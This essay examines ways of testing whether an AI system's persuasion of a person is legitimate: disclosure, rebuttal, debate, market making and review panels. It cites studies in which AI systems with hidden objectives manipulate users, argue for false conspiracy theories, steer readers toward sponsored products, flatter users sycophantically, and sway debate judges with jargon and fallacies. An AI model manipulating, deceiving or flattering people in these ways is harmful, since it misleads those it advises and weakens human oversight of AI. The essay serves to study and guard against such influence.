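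*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* compares disclosure before and after a subtler kind of influence. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants wrote about social issues while an AI tool suggested biased completions for their sentences, and their attitudes moved towards the tool's position. In the second experiment, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but neither disclosure reduced the shift.

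People who learned of the bias afterwards and kept their new attitudes would seem to pass a disclosure test. But most participants denied that the tool had influenced them, so they may have thought the bias had nothing to do with their own views. Like the students in the busing study, they would also need to see their earlier answers.

More specific disclosure may work better, at least during a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an AI system with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, an interface identified the manipulative tactics in the system's replies and explained the incentives behind them. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the system's objective than those of people without the interface. But every participant had a manipulative adviser, so the study can't show whether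 similar warnings would have made people resist good advice just as strongly.

Studies that disclose deception afterwards sometimes also give participants other help. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants also had a conversation correcting the false claims before they rated their belief again, so the study can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of the correction.

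### Wrong verdicts in both directions

Harmful steering can pass a disclosure test. Suppose the woman with the technology fund learns that the company behind her AI adviser earns a commission on it. She thinks everyone in finance earns a commission, and keeps the fund. If a cheaper fund would have suited her better, she has endorsed a bad recommendation knowing the adviser's motive. The disclosure gave her a reason to be suspicious without showing how much the advice had cost her.

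The test can also turn people against a correct view. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the full disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, of which 27 leaned Conservative and 23 leaned Labour. Their method pulls the estimate for each policy towards the average, which makes the consistency of this result slightly less striking. But if even a few of those policies were good, the disclosure made people less receptive to good policies as well as bad ones. Participants saw the same information about the chatbot's methods whichever policy it was promoting, so that information could not help them tell which policies deserved support.

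Resentment might make this worse. People who saw the full disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. They may have been right about the campaign, but campaigners can behave badly in a good cause, so a tester should ask about the persuader and the view separately. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, revealed the chatbot's hidden incentive to participants and asked how strongly they agreed that it was morally wrong. Someone could agree strongly and still have good reasons to hold the view the chatbot had argued for.

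It's hard to know how often people change their minds out of resentment. Salvi and colleagues attribute the fall in the number of people keeping their books to reactance, which is resistance to a perceived attempt at control. Some readers may well have felt this. But learning that a book was sponsored also gave them less reason to trust the chatbot's recommendation, so giving up the book could have been sensible. The choice between a book and a dollar doesn't distinguish reactance from this loss of trust.

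### When the persuader also shapes the approval

Philosophers have a similar test for whether a desire is really a person's own. In Harry Frankfurt's and Gerald Dworkin's theories, this depends on her higher-order attitudes, such as whether she approves of having the desire. As Quante (2012) explains in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception of personal autonomy*, Christman started from these theories and added a historical condition about how she acquired the desire.

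*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's three 1991 conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

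The disclosure test resembles Christman's first condition, with two differences. Christman's conditions are about whether a desire is the person's own, and the desire need not be for something good. Likewise, a belief can be fully someone's own and still be false. The first condition also depends on whether the person would have resisted the desire as it developed, whereas a debriefing takes place after the person has already changed.

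That second difference leads to a well-known objection. A manipulator who can instil a desire may also be able to instil approval of the way it arose. The person can then inspect the whole process and find nothing to resist. Christman's second condition deals with some of these cases, such as hypnosis that stops her from questioning what happened. It helps less when the manipulator leaves her ability to reflect intact but changes the standards she applies when reflecting.

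Suppose the charity's AI system first convinces the woman that only small-minded people ask who paid for a moral argument. Later she learns about the charity, thinks it over calmly and approves. Christman could say that the earlier persuasion inhibited her reflection. But he would then have to explain how that persuasion differs from an ordinary moral education, which also teaches people what to object to. Her approval can't settle the matter, because the dispute is about whether to trust it.

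A partial remedy is to ask her beforehand which kinds of influence she would object to, then compare her answer with what the system did. She answers before the system has had a chance to change her standards. But the comparison leaves out any better standards she has learned since, as does any judgement by her old values.

### Disclosure as a warning sign

At least one AI developer has a heuristic based on imagined disclosure. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and is used in their training, calls influence "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude wouldn't feel comfortable sharing it or expects the person would be upset to learn about it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instead has a general prohibition on using the company's models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

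Under Anthropic's heuristic, a model should be suspicious of its influence on a person if it expects her to be upset on learning of it. The heuristic is weaker than an endorsement test because expecting her not to be upset doesn't prove that the influence is acceptable. The model is also meant to apply it while still deciding how to influence her, when it is less likely to have already changed what would upset her.

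The rule is hard to rely on because the persuader applies it to itself. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document. One of its models, Claude Opus 4.5, was among the five that steered readers in the book experiments, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models within any group. The rule also depends on people minding being steered, and most of the readers who had kept their books still wanted them after the debriefing. A model that correctly predicted their reactions might have seen little reason to hold back.

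## Is surviving a rebuttal enough?

Waiting and disclosure give a person no new arguments about her view. In a rebuttal test, the tester has someone argue against the view and then asks whether she still holds it. The woman who rewrote her will might hear that people in 2300 will probably be much richer than she is, or that nobody can predict what a bequest will do after its first century. If she keeps the new will, her view has survived the rebuttal.

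Testers can present a single rebuttal and ask the listener for a verdict straight afterwards, or let the persuader and critic reply to each other for several rounds. They can also have both sides argue in front of her from the start, so that she never hears the persuader alone, or let her question whichever points she doubts.

In the notation of the first section, all of these add to *r*, the rebuttals she meets. Unlike a disclosure, *r* can depend on *w*, the truth of the matter. Suppose she meets the best available rebuttal, it is presented as well as the persuader's case, and she fully understands it. If she still holds her view, probably no argument found so far would change her mind. She could still be wrong, because the decisive argument may be undiscovered or she may be stubborn, but her endorsement would be worth much more than one she gave after only a delay. Experiments suggest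 that each of these three conditions often fails.

### Corrections after a conspiracy theory

The best-known evidence that rebuttals work against AI persuasion comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the conspiracy study mentioned in the previous section. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI system that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

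In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two shifts wasn't significant for either model. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false, so the false side was about as persuasive as the true one. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger.

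The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them was 11.0 points. So a tester who makes both sides stick to the facts may create a truth advantage that wasn't there before. But the restricted model could still raise belief in a conspiracy by selecting suggestive facts. And on a question of value, there may be few false premises to forbid.

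After the conversations in favour of a conspiracy, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted the first copy's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level. This is reassuring, since nearly all the theories were false and people therefore finished closer to the truth, on average, than they began.

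Without that knowledge, the result would be much harder to interpret. One speaker raised a belief and the next lowered it by more, which would also happen if the last speaker always won. A tester who saw this pattern in beliefs about what people owe to future generations couldn't tell whether the rebuttal had exposed a bad argument or led someone to abandon a good one.

Some evidence suggests that people weren't just siding with the last speaker. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also corrected false claims the AI had made while arguing against conspiracies, and the drop in belief remained. But these corrections did not argue for the conspiracies. To find out how much the last word matters, the researchers would have had to follow a sound argument against a conspiracy with a persuasive case for it. Judging by the first experiment, that case might have worked quite well.

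### Debates before a human judge

In a debate, the listener hears both sides before she makes up her mind. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 having two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question while a human judge decides between them. They wanted to help people supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, and they hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

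Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe mixed early results on debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Without that difference in access, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered unaided.

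Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, and gave them claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side and answered the judge's questions.

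Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The difference is clearer among judges who began with little confidence in their answers:

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| Single adviser | 53.6% | 40.7% |

After a debate, judges who had started out wrong were about five times as likely to change their answer as judges who had started out right. With a single adviser, they were only 1.3 times as likely. People often dispute these claims, and a change of mind about them was a much better sign of the truth after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, at least among these unsure judges.

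However, the debaters could cite scientific references, and those references supported the correct side. No similar references exist for whether a person in 2300 matters as much as a neighbour. Debate may help people by bringing out evidence, and if so, it will help less on questions where there is little evidence to bring out.

Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer debaters (two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and questions about obscure science and technology. Across five experiments with 507 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard a single adviser. The gain from debate is encouraging, but some of it may be regression to the mean, since guessing alone would produce 50% accuracy.

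Nobody can calculate accuracy on questions without a right answer. The same group had already tried debate on 145 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025). The judge was an AI model, so the results may not carry over to people. When the debaters spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, even though the researchers varied which models argued and which side each took. They suspect that the judge's prior opinions were largely responsible, but one side may have had the better case. Both explanations fit the verdicts, so it is hard to use surviving a debate as evidence of merit on such questions.

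### When the persuader argues better than its critic

If a tester asks a human expert to rebut an AI system, the expert may lose because the system is better at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. For most of the conversations, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI.

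The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The table shows how much each group persuaded people, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

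| Persuader | Shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

No human persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

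The humans and the AI never argued against each other, so the study doesn't directly show who would win a rebuttal. As a rough guide, if their effects simply add up, and an AI raises support for a policy by 13.9 points before an elite debater lowers it by 8.3, people still end up 5.6 points more favourable than they started. The AI would have the same advantage whichever side it argued. So a view could survive a human rebuttal because the persuader was skilled.

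The AI wrote replies of 294 words on average and sent them almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A tester could therefore make a contest between a human and an AI fairer by giving both the same number of words and the same time.

But equal limits wouldn't necessarily favour the side that was right. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, which predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also nearly unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up.

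A tester could also ask for the verdict much later. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again after five to ten months, when the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Waiting that long would reduce the persuader's advantage but also leave little of either side's case to judge.

Style can change the result of a debate even when both sides have the same evidence and the same number of turns. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some debates, the researchers had one side use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated emphasis on an early impression.

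These devices moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, across culprits and innocents. The researchers kept only devices that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less. The longer speeches contained an additional reason, which might deserve some weight. Still, a false accusation could gain votes without any new evidence from the story.

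Judges who correctly identified which side was using such a device were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% of other judges). Warning people about these devices might therefore help, although judges who already disbelieved a speech may have been quicker to notice its tricks. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave only other reasons. A judge deciding what people owe to future generations has no physical evidence to cite.

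### Whether the listener argues back

Listeners often supply part of the rebuttal themselves by looking for holes in an argument, but they seem to do this less when the argument comes from an AI. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments that he and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether exercising is better in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote every reply and argued against the participant's starting view.

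People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Better arguments from the AI can't explain the difference, because the same model wrote both sets of replies. In pilot studies, participants described AI as having fixed positions or as unable to hold real opinions. Tomaino concludes that they saw little point in trying to change its mind. People may argue harder about moral or political questions than about exercise, so the effect could be smaller for those questions.

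When a test lets the listener choose the questions, she may not ask any, and the answers to those she does ask may only strengthen the persuader's case. In a study reported by MIT Sloan, consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The more they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer.

The COVID-19 experiment gives some idea of how much a listener's own questions help. In 140 of the single-adviser sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Although judges could question the adviser, they gave up the right answer in about half of these sessions. When the judge started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, judges switched to the right answer 75% of the time. Their questions may have helped them distinguish good advice from bad to some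 degree, but Rahman and colleagues had no comparison group that heard the adviser without asking questions.

Asking a listener to explain the rebuttal in her own words before she gives her verdict would at least show whether she understood it. But she might understand it perfectly and still give it too little weight, for example because she enjoyed talking to the persuader.

### Whether anyone has found the best rebuttal

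Since AI systems argue better than human experts, a tester might ask an AI system to write the rebuttal. In the conspiracy experiments, another copy of the persuader wrote it, and in the debates about COVID-19 and about obscure science and technology, the two sides were copies of the same model. This makes the contest more equal, but the copies have the same training. Neither is likely to raise an objection that their training didn't include, and one copy may not attack a bad argument from the other if the model rates that argument as convincing.

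There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The closest comes from an experiment in which Carro and colleagues gave each AI judge on a panel either a true or a false background belief, showed the panel a debate, and then had its members discuss the answer. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong answer adopted the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from different companies, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively.

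Discussion therefore tended to spread errors among copies and correct them in mixed panels. The mixed judges were also given different demographic profiles, which may explain part of the difference, and judging a debate is a different task from writing a rebuttal. Even so, it seems sensible to get rebuttals from several companies' models, and from human experts whose points an AI can then write up. Models from different companies probably still share some blind spots, because they are trained on much of the same public text.

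A weaker critic might have different blind spots but lack the skill to challenge the persuader. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) refers to 2025 research that compared four ways of supervising an AI system. According to the paper, debate worked best for a given skill gap, but all four methods succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

Two exchanges between human forecasters show that disagreement can persist even with knowledgeable critics and plenty of time. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, including specialists and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Over several months they made forecasts, shared their reasons and tried to persuade one another. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction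 by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

The institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to work through their disagreement for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The researchers doubted that misunderstanding explained much of the gap.

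Both groups' views had survived weeks of rebuttal from informed opponents, yet their final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. People can reasonably disagree about a probability when they start from different assumptions. But a tester who accepted every view that survived rebuttal would have to accept both, and no outcome will arrive in time to help the tester choose between them.

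### Testing whether order decided the result

A tester can at least check whether a case won because it came first or last. She randomly divides people into two groups and gives both groups the same two cases, one group hearing the supporting case first and the other hearing the opposing case first. She needs separate groups because people who have already heard both cases can't hear them fresh in the other order.

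Here are two invented examples, in which everyone starts with an average agreement of 50 out of 100.

| | Supporting case first | Opposing case first | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 62 | 44 | 18 | 53 |
| Question B | 55 | 54 | 1 | 54.5 |

On question A, both groups heard the same material in a different order, so the 18-point gap between them must come from the order unless it is due to chance. Agreement ended at 62 in the group that heard the supporting case first and at 44 in the group that heard it second, so speaking first was an advantage. A tester who ran only the first order would report that support for the view had survived the rebuttal, while one who ran only the second would report that the supporting case had failed.

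Averaging the two orders gives 53, close to the result for question B. The average is a fairer summary of how the two cases compare, but it doesn't make the individual verdicts on question A any more trustworthy, because many of those people would have answered differently if the speakers had swapped places.

On question B, the order made almost no difference, which removes one reason for doubt but doesn't show that 55 is the right answer. Both cases may omit the same important fact, or the supporting case may contain an appealing mistake that the opposing side never catches. People might also converge because they paid little attention to either case and stayed close to where they began. A persuader whose arguments are equally appealing wherever they come in the order would pass this test even if the arguments were unsound.

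The detective debates show why the tester has to run both orders. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the same speaking order in every version of each one, so the gap may be due to speaking order, or the two stories in which the culprit's accuser went first may have been easier to solve.

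In other studies, the direction of the order effect varies. *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary moved people's ratings more when they saw it before user reviews, while the reviews had about the same effect in either position. Showing people human opinions first might therefore reduce an AI's influence. *When Order Matters* (2026) also found an advantage for speaking first among AI agents. In the debates about moral dilemmas, however, taking turns usually favoured the second debater, who could answer the first and had the last word in each round.

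More rounds of debate may reduce the effect of speaking order. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that speaking order affected AI agents' attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence early in a debate, but that the attitudes had mostly converged by the closing remarks. A tester can't correct for an order effect by always giving one side the last word, because the effect can favor either the first or the last speaker. A reviewer who had never heard the persuader's case would be susceptible too, because she would also have to hear the arguments in some order.

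### Hearing every possible argument

A critic of the rebuttal test can always say that one more argument might have changed the result. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) describes a procedure that repeatedly searches for such an argument. One AI model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the adversary, looks for a message that will move the person's view as far as possible from that prediction. The first model then revises its prediction in light of the message, and the process repeats.

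The prediction behaves like a price in a market, and the adversary like a trader who profits by moving it. Let *p* be the predicted belief and *h*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) the person's belief after she has heard the messages *x*₁ to *xₙ*. The procedure settles when

*h*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*, *x*) = *p* for every possible further message *x*.

No remaining argument can then persuade her to reject the prediction. If training works perfectly, the first model learns to give this final answer immediately, without anyone having to go through the arguments. In the case of the woman's will, the model would predict what she would conclude about future generations once no objection or reply could change her mind.

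This would solve the problem of the missing rebuttal. If a decisive objection existed and she would recognise it, the adversary would have a reason to find it. The adversary would also have a reason to expose manipulation if learning about it would change her mind. In practice nobody can search every possible message, so the procedure would stop when the adversary could find no more messages, and it might have missed the best argument.

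The deeper difficulty is that *h* describes how she responds to messages, whatever their merit. The adversary can send flattery and false claims as well as arguments, and if one of these changes her belief permanently, the final prediction will include its effect. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and presents it as replacing a contest of persuasion with an equilibrium of incentives. In Hubinger's version, though, the incentives are to predict and change what a person believes, so the equilibrium can be only as truthful as her responses.

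There may also be more than one equilibrium. On question A, two groups heard the same two cases in different orders and ended at 62 and 44. If no further message could move either group, both numbers would be equilibria, and the order of the messages could determine which one the procedure reached. Training a system to reach an equilibrium would also reward it for finding arguments that survive rebuttal, whether through merit or persuasive force.

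## Can a panel of future reviewers stand in for the outcome?

In most of the tests so far, the persuaded person gives the final verdict. A tester who doubts that person can judge fairly might ask a panel of other people, or ask the same person again after many years, and treat their verdict as if it were the outcome. This works only if their verdict depends more on *w*, the truth of the matter, than on what the persuader said.

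### Who could sit on the panel

A tester could ask five obvious kinds of reviewer to judge the woman's new belief that people in 2300 have as strong a claim on her as her neighbours do.

| Reviewers | What they may know that she didn't | How the persuader could reach them |
|---|---|---|
| The same person years later | Objections she has met since; what living by the view is like | It already has, and she may have forgotten her old view or built a life around the new one |
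| Unexposed reviewers now | Opposing arguments that the persuader left out | Through the summary of the case they read, or through friends it has persuaded |
| Domain experts | The published arguments and the standard mistakes | Through the literature, or through AI tools they use in their work |
| A later generation | Arguments and facts that nobody has yet discovered | Through schools, laws and books shaped by the people it persuaded |
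| AI models playing any of these parts | Whatever their training text contains | Through that text, through the prompt, or because the model is a copy of the persuader |

Unexposed reviewers, who judge the question without having met the persuader's arguments, may reject the woman's view only because they don't know the argument that convinced her, which may be a good one. They are therefore a less safe choice than they seem. If the tester shows them the argument, they are no longer unexposed. A neutral writer could first restate it in plain prose to reduce the effect of the persuader's skill, but the tester would then have to trust the writer.

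A more basic drawback of a later generation is that nobody can ask it anything, so the tester has to guess what it would say by consulting forecasters or having an AI model play the part. A verdict from "future reviewers" is therefore a present-day prediction, and a persuader can influence the person or model making it.

### When it makes sense to defer to a later judgement

Philosophers have worked out a rule for deferring to one's own future opinions. Bas van Fraassen (1995) defended a general version of a principle called Reflection, which he had first proposed in his paper "Belief and the Will". Let *p*₀ be a person's probabilities now and *p*₁ her probabilities at some later time. For any claim *A*, the original principle requires that

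*p*₀(*A*, given that *p*₁(*A*) = *x*) = *x*.

If she learned that she would be 90% confident of *A* tomorrow, she should be 90% confident today. So her present confidence should equal the average of the levels she might reach later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose the woman with the technology fund will read a report on it tonight, and thinks the report is equally likely to leave her 80% or 30% confident that the fund will beat its rivals. She should be 55% confident now. This seems right because tonight she will know everything she knows now, plus what is in the report.

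In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen described a case where Reflection goes wrong, involving a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who expects to take it tomorrow can predict that she will be sure she can fly, but this gives her no reason to believe it today. *Diachronic Rationality* (Maher, 1992) gives a more familiar example. Reflection requires you to be certain now that if you ever became sure you could drive safely after ten drinks, you would be right.

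In reply, van Fraassen compared most such cases to the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would derange him. According to *Diachronic Dutch Books*, the person in a typical counterexample suspects that she may later fail to conditionalize, that is, to adjust her probabilities to new evidence as her earlier probabilities require. Forgetting is another exception, because a later self who has lost evidence is less able to judge.

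So it makes sense to defer to a later judgement when it will rest on more evidence, properly weighed, with nothing important lost. But a tester doesn't yet know whether hearing a persuader is like reading the report or like taking the drug, because that is what the test is meant to find out. The principle also covers only a person's own future opinions. Extending it to other people requires the further assumption that they start from roughly the same place as that person.

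These conditions become harder to meet when the persuader has already influenced the reviewers' society. Suppose a tester gives a moral view a 50% chance of being right, and reviewers fifty years from now would endorse it with probability 0.9 if it is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. Their endorsement would raise that chance to 75%. Now suppose the persuader spends those fifty years promoting the view, so that the two probabilities become 0.95 and 0.85. An endorsement would then raise the chance only to 53%. A rejection would still be informative, because it would lower the chance to 25%.

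The reviewers in this example could all reason carefully from what their teachers, friends and newspapers told them. But if they would have given the opposite verdict had the persuader spent fifty years promoting the opposite view, a tester who defers to them is deferring to the persuader.

### How much a larger panel helps

Asking more people reduces the effect of individual quirks, but the benefit depends on how far their errors go together. Suppose *n* reviewers rate the woman's view from 0 to 100. Each rating has variance *σ*², and the average correlation between two reviewers' errors is *ρ*. The sum of the ratings contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, which average *ρσ*². Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's average:

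variance of the average = *σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

An average of *m* independent ratings has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

| Reviewers | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.05 | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
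| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred reviewers are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 5, because its limit is 1/*ρ*. Lowering the correlation to 0.05 would more than triple the effective number for the same hundred people. A tester with a limited budget should therefore look for reviewers from different countries and traditions before increasing the size of the panel. Reviewers who went to the same schools or consult the same AI system will tend to make the same mistakes, and so may reviewers who talk to each other before answering, as people do in a deliberative poll.

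The formula deals only with errors that vary from one panel to another. A persuader that has influenced everyone does something worse. Let *u* be the average rating that reviewers would have given if the persuader had never existed, *b* the amount by which it has shifted all of them, and *ε* each reviewer's own independent error. Then

rating of reviewer *i* = *u* + *b* + *ε*ᵢ,

average rating = *u* + *b* + (average of the *ε*ᵢ).

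The last term shrinks as the panel grows, but *b* stays the same size. Suppose *u* is 50, the persuader has shifted everyone by 10 points, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 20. A hundred reviewers will average about 60, with a standard error of 2. Ten thousand will also average about 60, with a standard error of 0.2. Someone who looked only at the margin of error would trust the second panel more, though the persuader has shifted both equally.

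The shift doesn't appear in *ρ* either, because correlation measures how errors vary together, and a shift that is the same for everyone doesn't vary. A panel whose errors have zero correlation can still be 10 points off.

Even *ρ* is hard to estimate on an unresolvable question. When a question has a known answer, researchers can calculate each reviewer's error and see whether the errors are correlated. But when a hundred reviewers agree about what people owe to future generations, researchers can't tell whether the reviewers are all right or share a mistake. A tester can at best measure the correlation on resolvable questions and hope that it is similar on the unresolvable one.

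### Whether experts are harder to sway

Experts might be less affected by irrelevant influences because they know the standard arguments on a question. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this with moral dilemmas that professional philosophers know well. In one, "Switch", a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, "Push", the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path.

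People judge Switch more harshly if they have just read Push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* that such order effects were about as large among philosophers as in two comparison groups. At the end of the study, participants also said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine is a standard explanation of why it might be acceptable to flip the switch but not to push the man.

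Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of dilemmas so that their effects would reinforce each other, the figures were 70% and 28%. Specialists in ethics with doctorates did little better, at 62% and 29%. All of these philosophers had read the same dilemmas before answering, so the order alone seems to have determined whether a majority of them accepted a famous moral principle.

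That result did not hold up in a larger study. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 59% of those who read Switch first supported the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who read it second, which is not a significant difference.

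The effect on individual dilemmas did recur. On a scale where 7 meant "extremely morally bad", participants gave flipping the switch an average of 3.2 when they read about it first and 4.2 when they read about it second, and philosophers' ratings shifted at least as much as the others'. Wording had an even larger effect in a separate task about disasters, where participants chose between a safe rescue plan and a risky one with the same expected number of deaths. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky plan when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32% when they were worded in terms of lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

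Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and different ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long to answer as the others. Reflection did change their judgments, with 39% rating the two boxcar dilemmas as equally bad, compared with 54% of the others. But it did not reduce the effects of order or wording. These effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on the problem or had already held a stable opinion about it. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, later research has confirmed the findings about philosophers.

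A minute or two of thought is much less than experts would give a question over a year, with colleagues looking for their mistakes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their own results and are still inclined to think that enough expertise would protect people. They also allow that some of the shifts might be rational. So the experiments leave open whether a slow, well-organised panel of experts would do better, but a tester can't assume that credentials or a request to think carefully will be enough.

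An order effect is a good example of the shift *b*. If every expert on a panel reads the persuader's case first, that order may push all of them the same way, and hiring more experts will not help. Having half of the panel read the opposing case first would help, but only because the tester knows about this influence and can vary it. She can't do the same with future reviewers, because she can't arrange for half of a generation to grow up without the persuader.

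### Outside readers and AI reviewers

Personal conflicts are a useful test of unexposed reviewers because many people have asked strangers to judge theirs. On the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, people describe a dispute from their own lives and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. The answer depends on interpretation and values, and no later event will settle it.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models 2,000 forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The forum's readers had no more facts than the models, since both were reading the poster's own account.

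This figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the models favour the user, because the sample included only posts where the poster was to blame. A model that guessed at random would also have cleared about half of them. Better evidence comes from general requests for advice, where the models endorsed the asker's actions about 48% more often than people did.

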